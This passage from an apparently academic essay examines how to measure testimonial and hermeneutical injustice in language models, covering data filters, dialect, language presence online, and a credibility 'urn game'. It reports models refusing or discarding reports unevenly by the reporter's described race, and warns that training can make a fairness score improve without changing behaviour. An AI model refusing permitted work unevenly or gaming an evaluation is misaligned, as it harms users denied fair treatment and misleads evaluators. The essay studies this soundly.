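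These figures also imply that both students voted to keep about 380 sentences, both voted to remove about 45, and they split on 75. When one of them wanted to remove a sentence, the other usually disagreed. The rule for splits therefore matters, because about 91% of the whole sample would be kept if one vote was enough to keep a sentence, but only 76% if it took both.

The sample is not representative either, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Two readers found much of the flagged text acceptable, but this doesn't show what share of all flagged text people would keep. The results are not broken down by group, so they also don't show whether the systems made more mistakes about transgender people than about cisgender people. The most common reasons for keeping a sentence were practical information (76 sentences) and political viewpoints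 (54). Group representation accounted for 37 and first-person testimony for 16.

### Text about a group and text by its members

A measure of hermeneutical marginalization has to account for who wrote a text as well as whom it mentions. One of the sentences that an annotator wanted to keep for the sake of sex workers' visibility advertises "our call girls in Hyderabad." An agency probably wrote it, and removing it would take away nothing that sex workers have said about their own lives. A transgender woman's essay about grief may never mention her gender, in which case the audit would not count its loss.

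Dialect is a better clue to authorship than a mention of the group, but it is still unreliable. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente et al., 2025) used a classifier to find African American English (AAE) in 12 training sets, then had native speakers read a sample from C4. The readers thought 51% of the texts they judged to have features of AAE were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. The readers found features of AAE in only 23% of the texts the classifier was most confident about, and many of its errors were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

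Even so, *Data Caricatures* counts AAE in C4 both with and without the blocklist, which the audit does not. The blocklist removed about 8% of all pages but 37% of the pages that the classifier labeled as AAE. Some of that difference reflects swearing in song lyrics. Deas and colleagues also found that 13 of 16 newer filters were more likely to remove AAE than mainstream English. But most of the filters were more likely to keep transcripts of everyday AAE conversation, which are rare online, than lyrics and tweets. The researchers therefore suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

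The most direct evidence about authors comes from websites' "about" pages. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used these pages to learn who was behind 10.3 million sites, then tested ten filters on a page from each. One filter, meant to keep only English text, was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from Eastern Asia as pages from Northern Europe. It sometimes misclassified English as another language, or gave a page a lower score for including a translation. Quality filters also slightly favored pages by people in prestigious occupations. Lucy and colleagues did not examine race or gender, which people seldom state on such pages. They add that removal is not always harmful, because some writers do not want developers to use their work.

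None of this shows that missing text leaves a model without a concept. *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It measured how well small models trained on different mixtures of data predicted 3,405 real sentences containing queer slang. The models that showed the least bias against queer people on a separate test tended to predict the slang worst. One possible explanation is that some mixtures contain less text about queer people, both hostile and friendly. If so, a developer who checked only for bias would mistake a model that had seen little text about queer people for a fair one.

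Researchers could test whether the blocklist causes gaps in a model's concepts by training two copies of a model, one on C4 with the blocklist applied and one on C4 without it, then running the graded test of concepts on both. If only the model trained on the filtered version failed to apply a group's concept, that would be evidence that the exclusion caused the failure.

### Languages with little presence online

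Some languages are nearly absent from the data before any filter runs. In *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, Khanna and Li compare how strong 7,613 living languages are among their speakers with how present they are online. Their vitality score combines a language's number of native speakers with a rating of how widely institutions use it and parents pass it on. Their digitality score combines its presence in Common Crawl, Wikipedia, an archive of language resources, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. They put both scores on a common scale and subtract vitality from digitality, so a negative result means a language is weaker online than among its speakers. Javanese has little presence online despite having more than 69 million speakers, while Icelandic has a large presence for a language with 320,000 speakers.

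| Category | Vitality | Digitality | Share of languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongholds | High | High | 33% |
| Digital Echoes | Low | High | 6% |
| Fading Voices | Low | Low | 36% |
| Invisible Giants | High | Low | 27% |

The shares add up to 102%, which is more than rounding can explain. Khanna and Li also say they divided the languages at the median of each score, so half should be above the median for vitality, but in the table 60% are. They may have used the average instead. They also describe the roughly 2,000 Invisible Giants as languages with millions of speakers, which is doubtful because a language can have above-median vitality with far fewer. Elsewhere they say only that these languages have millions of speakers collectively.

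Khanna and Li call the mismatch between the two scores a direct source of hermeneutical injustice. But Javanese speakers, like Hindi speakers with their kinship terms, already have their language's concepts and understand one another. They may lack a chatbot that works well in Javanese, which is closer to what Kay and colleagues call hermeneutical access injustice. *Surfacing and Applying Meaning* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan, interprets Fricker's idea broadly to include exclusion from forming, accessing or applying interpretive resources. On that reading, the language gap might count as hermeneutical injustice, but only where people need the missing resources to make sense of their lives.

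The scores are better evidence of marginalization, since people who write nothing online in their own language cannot shape what a model learns from text in that language. But the evidence is still indirect. A Javanese speaker who posts in Indonesian contributes to the web without raising the score for Javanese, and, as Khanna and Li point out, scholars and clergy can produce a lot of text in a language that few people still speak. Khanna and Li attribute the overall pattern to colonial rule. Their map shows many underrepresented languages in Africa and Asia, but they do not test that explanation against others, such as income or internet access.

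### When an omission counts as erasure

Both studies, like Mollema's account of hermeneutical erasure, describe missing text as a kind of erasure or invisibility. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) lists six things that a researcher must specify before claiming erasure. It defines erasure as a *de-emphasis* of a *target* in an *object of analysis* that should reflect some *base knowledge*. The comparison is with an *alternative* that does less to reproduce certain *background conditions*, such as a historical injustice.

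The definition was written with models' outputs in mind, but it could also apply to the selection of training data. In the audit, automated systems flagged a sentence that the annotators would have kept. It was about a Black woman in the early 1970s whose songs about sexual pleasure the public disliked, despite the rise of feminism.

| Component | How a researcher might specify it for this sentence |
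|---|---|
| Target | Black women's public expression of their sexuality |
| Object of analysis | A training set after filtering |
| Base knowledge | What people have written in English about popular music |
| Background conditions | A history of silencing Black women who spoke about sex |
| Alternative | A training set whose filter removed pornography but kept music criticism |
| De-emphasis | The loss of this sentence and others like it |

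The charge against the filter depends heavily on what the filter is compared with. An unfiltered training set, the obvious alternative, might do more to reproduce the injustice, because it would keep the sentence along with a great deal of pornography that demeans Black women. The researcher also has to show that the alternative would make the singer noticeably more prominent. Losing one sentence makes little difference if thousands of other pages about the singer survive the filter.

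An omission must also continue a background injustice to count as unjust. For example, two of the guardrails also flagged an advertisement for cannabis sweets. Deleting it from a training set would make the seller less prominent, and one can easily imagine a training set that kept it. But the deletion is only an omission unless someone can identify an unjust pattern that it continues.

Stranisci and colleagues never describe the training set they would prefer, so by this standard the audit's flag rates do not yet establish the "epistemic erasure" they report. Khanna and Li name a background injustice, colonial rule, and imply an alternative in which each language is as strong online as it is among its speakers, but they do not explain why the two should match. Liu and colleagues raise a similar objection to an earlier measure of "geographic erasure," which compared how often a model named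 a country after the words "I am from" with that country's share of the world's English speakers.

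## What a measured difference cannot establish

Liu and colleagues require anyone who claims erasure to identify the unjust pattern that an omission continues. A charge of testimonial injustice needs similar evidence, because a hearer can give two speakers different credibility without wronging either. The philosophers Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez argue that nobody can provide such evidence in a single case, at least when the hearer is unaware of being prejudiced.

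### Three facts about a single case

On their account, to establish testimonial injustice one would have to show that the hearer has an identity prejudice, that this prejudice led the hearer to give the speaker less credibility, and that the speaker deserved more. They use Fricker's example of a very shy person whose shifty manner leads an interviewer to distrust her, and add that he is a white man and she is an African American woman. He may apply the same rule of thumb about shifty people to everyone, or he may apply it more harshly to her. Psychologists' tests for hidden prejudice, which often time how quickly people pair words, cannot show which he is doing, because the same person's score changes from week to week and the scores predict behavior poorly.

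Even the standard example of testimonial injustice, Tom Robinson's trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, is open to dispute. Contrary to Fricker's reading, De Bruin (2025), in *Self-fulfilling testimonial injustice*, thinks one can reasonably take the novel to suggest that the jurors knew Robinson was innocent and convicted him anyway. If so, they did not misjudge his credibility, and the trial may not be a case of testimonial injustice.

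Causes are easier to establish in a model than in an interviewer, because researchers can repeat a question with one cue changed and the model won't remember the first time. In one comparison from their urn game, Arnold and colleagues found that a model discarded a schoolboy's report in 77% of sessions when the prompt described him as Black and 17% when it described him as white. If those rates held over 100 sessions each, at least 60 of the 77 discarded reports would not have been discarded had the prompt described the boy as white. Nobody could identify which ones, because the model's answers vary from run to run. But if a model always picks the most probable next token, the same prompt should produce the same answer every time. If changing the cue then changes the answer, this shows that the cue made the difference in that case.

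A word causes the measured difference, but that word may not represent a group in the way researchers assume. When the models in Arnold and colleagues' study discarded a report and explained why, 65% of the English explanations mentioned "Black" as an identity. In Spanish, none mentioned *negro*, the ordinary translation, but 70% mentioned *afrodescendiente*. A model's explanations are an unreliable guide to what influenced it, but these suggest that the models react to particular words.

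Establishing the third fact, a real deficit, requires a standard for how much credibility the speaker deserved. Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez doubt that such a standard exists, since a cautious hearer with no prejudice may believe a stranger less than a trusting hearer who is prejudiced. They add that if someone rates women's résumés below identical ones from men, the difference could be a deficit for the women or an excess for the men.

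In the urn game, the choice of standard determines whether a group appears to have a credibility deficit or an excess. The model with the widest racial gap gave both groups a deficit relative to the reporters' true reliability of 0.8, but it had no earlier reports to judge them by. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, estimates reliability as (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2) when *s* of *n* earlier reports were true. With no earlier reports, it gives 0.5. By that standard, both groups had a credibility excess, of 0.19 for reporters described as Black and 0.28 for those described as white. The gap between the groups is 0.09 by either standard.

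A speaker's track record removes much of this ambiguity. If nine of eleven checked reports were true, Laplace's rule puts the probability that the next one is true at 10/13, or about 0.77, so a model that answers 0.6 clearly gives the speaker too little credence. Claims whose truth is known are therefore most useful when the model is also given the outcomes of earlier claims.

A measured difference also doesn't establish that a model is prejudiced. Fluctuating test scores are less of a problem for models than for people, since researchers can repeat an association test thousands of times on the same unchanged model. But different cues for the same group can produce opposite results, so there may be no single stable attitude to find. Some psychologists also think that people's quick associations reflect stereotypes absorbed from their culture rather than their own hostility. That doubt applies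 even more to a model, because it learned its associations from people's writing.

Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez accept statistical evidence of unequal credibility across a population, and of a tendency in one hearer who judges many speakers. Matched pairs provide the second kind of evidence, so most audits survive their argument. The argument applies to a user who cites one dismissive answer as proof of testimonial injustice, though they do not conclude that such injustice is rare.

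### Whether a model can be prejudiced

By Fricker's definition, which de Bruin quotes, a prejudicial stereotype resists counter-evidence because of "an ethically bad affective investment," such as contempt for the group. A model without feelings has no such investment. Dogkas, in *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism*, argues that language models hold no moral beliefs and instead express a statistical average of human norms. The best argument for this position comes from Fricker's treatment of honest mistakes. She argues that an ethicist who mistook a colleague for a medic did him no testimonial injustice, because the "ethical poison" has to come from the hearer's own judgment. By this argument, a model that underrates a witness could harm him without doing him a testimonial injustice.

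One might reply that people can be biased without any such attitude. Johnson, in *Algorithmic Bias*, describes a simple program that guesses whether someone is good with computers. It uses a list of people's ages and whether each person is good with computers. For each new person, it finds the five people on the list who are closest in age and adopts the majority's label. If most of the older people on the list struggle with computers, the program will class a new older person as bad with them, even though its code contains no rule linking age to ability.

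Johnson compares this with a woman who hurries to help an elderly colleague, Jan, join a Zoom call, though she says she believes old people are as good with computers as anyone. She may unconsciously believe otherwise, or her mind may work like the program and compare Jan with people she has met. Anyone who would still call her biased in the second case has little reason not to call the program biased too.

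But Johnson uses "bias" for any assumption that fills gaps in the evidence, including the visual system's assumption that light comes from above, so a bias needs some further feature to count as a prejudice. According to *Prejudice as the misattribution of salience*, some prejudice consists entirely in which information is easiest to access, and a person is prejudiced against a group when that information is unduly organized around the group. The model in the urn game rated reporters described as Black slightly higher whenever it assessed them, but it might still be prejudiced on this account, because the word "Black" affected whether it considered a report about the color of a chip.

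Researchers could also drop the bad feeling from Fricker's definition and keep the resistance to evidence, which they can test. In a longer version of the urn game, the same reporter made twelve reports, and after each one the model saw the chip the reporter had drawn. Claude Opus 5 at first rated a reporter described as Black 0.90 for reliability and one described as white 0.82. The two had identical records, and by the last rounds its ratings of them were almost the same, so this stereotype did not resist evidence.

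The OpenAI models also ended with nearly equal ratings, but they are a weaker test because there was little initial difference for the evidence to correct. These prompts told the models that their estimates would be scored for accuracy, and the OpenAI models then discarded most first reports regardless of the reporter's race.

A model also doesn't retain what it learns in a conversation, so it starts with the same assumption about the next reporter, however many earlier reporters have proved it wrong. If a judge revised her opinion of every witness she came to know but began each trial with the same low expectation of Black witnesses, most people would call her prejudiced. Researchers who use resistance to evidence as their criterion for prejudice therefore need to say whether they mean evidence about one speaker or about the group.

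In *Implicit Bias as Unintentional Discrimination*, Asma proposes studying the discrimination itself instead of the attitude behind it. On that view, people discriminate implicitly when they respond unintentionally to facts that are irrelevant to their purpose and imply unfair treatment. Matched pairs are well suited to finding such responses, but researchers must still explain what purpose a model's answer serves and why the difference is unfair.

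A third position attributes the wrong to the people and institutions around the model. *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* argues that police forces, juries and complaints panels need the virtue of testimonial justice as individuals do, because people who cannot get a fair hearing cannot contest wrongful treatment. A complaints panel that sorts complaints with a model chose that model and can test it, let complainants appeal to a person, or stop using it, so it makes sense to hold the panel responsible. Hear This Idea's *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines* likewise suggests that institutions can be prejudiced, and that prejudice does not require false beliefs about a group.

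This position explains how a speaker could suffer an injustice even when the model that discounted her words is not to blame. *Testimonial Injustice and the Puzzle of Hearer Culpability* describes similar cases between people, in which the hearer is not culpable, and proposes a definition of testimonial injustice that accounts for wider social structures.

Developers may not be prejudiced either. Arnold and colleagues attribute the discarded reports to training intended to prevent discrimination. If that is right, the developers made a mistake while trying to be fair, which Fricker would not count as testimonial injustice. This defense fails once someone shows the developer the results. A company that then keeps selling the model unchanged is ignoring counter-evidence, though perhaps to save money rather than out of ill will toward the group.

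Society may also be at fault. Johnson points out that even carefully collected data can contain an objectionable pattern when discrimination has shaped the world the data describe. The people who collected the data need not have been prejudiced.

The third position fits the known facts about models best, but it drops Fricker's requirement that the hearer be prejudiced. A counterfactual gap cannot show which position is right, because all three are compatible with the same gap. Assigning responsibility requires other evidence, such as company records of what developers tested, what they found and what they did about it.

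### A wrong between people

Suppose a clerk gives two customers 0.3 less credibility than they deserve. The clerk has innocently confused one with a man who makes false claims, and distrusts the other because of her race. Only the second customer suffers a testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense. This example illustrates the main objection to measuring testimonial injustice as a distribution of credibility, which is that the wrong lies in how one person treats another rather than in how much credibility each person receives.

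Crawford's *Testimonial Injustice and Mutual Recognition* develops this idea from T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, in which people must be able to justify their conduct to one another. A prejudiced hearer cannot justify his response to the speaker, because she could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it.

In the example of the shop chatbot that sometimes asks for a photograph of a torn jacket, the shop could probably justify requiring a photograph from anyone claiming more than $50. It could not justify to speakers of African American English a rule that only they must send one. An audit using matched requests can reveal which rule the chatbot follows in effect, but whether customers could reasonably reject that rule is a moral question. The shop, rather than the chatbot, owes them a justification, because the chatbot is not a party to the relationship in the way a clerk would be.

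Quaresmini and colleagues largely accept the objection. They describe epistemic injustice as primarily a wrong to people as knowers, which can be separate from its social and economic results, and they call their formulas a deliberate simplification. But they reply that prejudiced judgments on a platform, repeated many times, add up to lasting differences in who gets heard. Those differences are one measurable aspect of the injustice.

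The reply is a sound defense of auditing, because a large, persistent deficit that follows group lines is a good reason to look for prejudice. But the reply also implies that a deficit of zero does not rule out prejudice. Luzzi argued this with the case of Kelly, whose colleague has two opposite prejudices that cancel out.

De Bruin describes another injustice that looking for a credibility deficit can miss, in which treating a speaker as unreliable changes the speaker until the judgment becomes accurate. Fricker noticed this in Marge Sherwood. The men around her dismiss her for so long that she grows frantic and half-articulate, and begins to look like the unreliable witness they took her for.

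Suppose a question-and-answer site uses a model to rank contributors. One group is right 80% of the time, but the model treats them as right 65% of the time, a deficit of 0.15. Because of their low rank, they get few questions and little feedback, and after two years they are right only 65% of the time. An auditor who arrived then would measure a deficit of zero and find the model accurate, although its treatment of the group has not improved. To detect the injustice, researchers would have to track contributors' reliability over time, and ideally compare them with similar people whom the model had ranked fairly from the start.

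### When identity is evidence

Most audits assume that a fair model would give both members of a matched pair the same credibility. This assumption is reasonable in the urn game, where a reporter's race has nothing to do with the color of a chip, but less so when people report on something that only their group experiences.

Suppose a city asks a model to assess comments about a new ramp at a train station. A wheelchair user and a passenger who walks each write that the ramp is too steep to use without help. Engineers have checked many earlier comments of this kind and found that wheelchair users were right 90% of the time and other passengers 60%. If the ramp was equally likely to be too steep or not before anyone commented, then, taken separately, the wheelchair user's comment deserves 90% credence and the other passenger's 60%.

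| | Wheelchair user | Other passenger | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence deserved | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Model 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Model 1 passes a test of equal treatment but gives the wheelchair user a credibility deficit of 0.15 and the other passenger an excess of the same size. The error grows when they disagree. If she writes that the ramp is too steep, he writes that it is fine, and their errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives an 86% probability that she is right. A model that trusts them equally gives the city a probability of only 50%. Model 2 has the correct gap between the two people but underrates both by 0.20, so a correct gap does not rule out a credibility deficit either.

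One could object that people can present any prejudice as evidence. Someone could equally defend a model that discounts what women write about car engines by saying that men have more experience. Fricker allows hearers to rely on stereotypes only if the stereotypes are reliable, and the ramp example depends on the engineers' checks. Without a record of such checks, a difference in credibility needs some other support, and equal treatment is the safer default.

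A speaker's identity can also stand in for relevant experience. The wheelchair user deserves more credence because she has tried the ramp. A porter who pushes wheelchairs up it every day may know as much, and a wheelchair user who has never been to the station may know less. If every version of a prompt states the speaker's relevant experience, identity adds less information, and equal treatment becomes a better standard again. Researchers could hold that experience fixed and vary the wheelchair user's race, which should not affect how much credence she receives.

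Equal treatment can also come from rejecting most reports, whoever makes them. Arnold and colleagues instructed a model to treat the description of the reporter as irrelevant and to assess everyone alike. The model then discarded between 63% and 93% of reports from every group, including reporters with no description at all.

### Who decides on the concepts

Measuring hermeneutical injustice also requires a standard, because someone has to decide which concepts a model ought to use. At present developers mostly decide, by choosing the training text and the people who rate answers. Some also give a model a store of selected information to draw on. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* cites a recent warning from researchers that designating some data as "knowledge" in this way can obscure harms to marginalized groups. For example, if the store contains a clinical handbook, a patient's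 own description can look like a mistake where it differs from the handbook.

Members of an affected group disagree, so letting the group decide can exclude a minority of its members, even though it is meant to prevent exclusion. Some deaf people regard deafness as a loss that medicine should treat, while others regard it as belonging to a community with its own language and culture. Suppose the hearing parents of a deaf baby ask a model what to expect, and 70 of 100 deaf raters prefer an answer that begins with sign language, while 30 prefer one that begins with cochlear implants. A model that always follows the majority will score well, but the parents will never hear how the other 30 see their lives.

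The formulas of Quaresmini and colleagues do not settle this. Their ideal for contributory injustice is that the shared stock of concepts includes everything marginalized people offer. A model could include both views of deafness and meet that ideal, but its answer would still have to start with one of them. Their ideal for hermeneutical marginalization, equal access to participation, is more useful here because it concerns the procedure. Researchers could publish, with the score, who chose the test concepts, who wrote the accounts and whether people with minority views had a say. The score could measure how often answers represented each view, instead of marking one view correct.

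People have more authority over some parts of their own accounts than others. If a man who lost his hearing at 50 writes that he is grieving, a model should not correct him by explaining that deafness is a culture, because he knows better than any panel of raters what the change has meant to him. He does not have the same authority over its medical cause, which an audiologist may understand better, or over what deafness means to people born deaf. A test could therefore score separately whether a model answers a speaker in terms he can recognize and whether its claims about causes or other people are accurate.

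Members of a group may also decide that a model should not have one of their concepts, for instance because it belongs to a ceremony that outsiders do not attend. A low score on that concept would then be the result the group wanted, but researchers who compiled the test from published sources without consulting the group would count it as a failure.

### Scores as training targets

Once researchers publish a score, developers have a reason to train models to improve it, and the score may then stop measuring what it used to. A model can learn to give equal ratings on the test pairs without changing its other behavior, as happened when training on single tweets did not reliably carry over to side-by-side comparisons.

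Johnson's "Proxy Problem" is that a program barred from using one attribute can rely on others that correlate with it. If a bank forbids a program to use an applicant's race, the program may use zip codes instead, which correlate with race because neighborhoods are often segregated. Similarly, a model trained to ignore first names might still respond to the name of a school or a church. Developers can weaken such links by adding training examples that contradict the stereotype. But Johnson warns that this can reduce accuracy, since the best available evidence for a judgment is often also a proxy for membership in a marginalized group, and concludes that no purely algorithmic solution exists.

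A score that penalizes only differences between matched reporters gives a perfect result to a model that answers 0.5 for everyone. Arnold and colleagues used a score that instead depends on whether each report was true. A model that gives a reliability of *q* scores 1 − (*q* − 1)² when the report is true and 1 − *q*² when it is false. With reporters who are truthful 80% of the time, the average scores are as follows.

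| Rating given to everyone | Racial gap | Average accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 |

A gap score cannot distinguish these three policies, but the accuracy score is highest for the correct rating. Calculating the accuracy score requires knowing which reports were true, so it can't be used for many of the claims that matter most, such as a patient's report of pain.

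Arnold and colleagues did not train any models on this score. They only described it in the prompt, but the description alone changed behavior in unexpected ways. When OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, at low reasoning effort, read that its estimates would be scored but never learned which reports were true, it discarded nearly every report and kept its rating at 0.5 for all twelve rounds. An early draft of the prompt added that hedging toward 0.5 would lose points. In one pilot session, this addition moved the rating of a reporter described as Black from 0.5 to 1.0, above the true value, and the researchers removed the sentence.

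Without a scoring rule in the prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer in 23% of sessions when the reporter was described as Black and 7% when the reporter was described as white. With the rule, it refused in none of 120 sessions. An auditor who included the rule would therefore have missed a difference in refusals that users could still encounter when they don't mention scoring.

If developers train a model on one set of pairs, evaluators should therefore test it on another set that the developers have not seen. The new set should signal the same groups through different cues, use new tasks such as refund requests or witness statements, and omit any mention of a test. It should also include claims whose truth is known and cases like the ramp, where equal ratings would be wrong. If the gap closes on the training pairs but remains on the new ones, training has improved the model's score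 more than its treatment of those groups.
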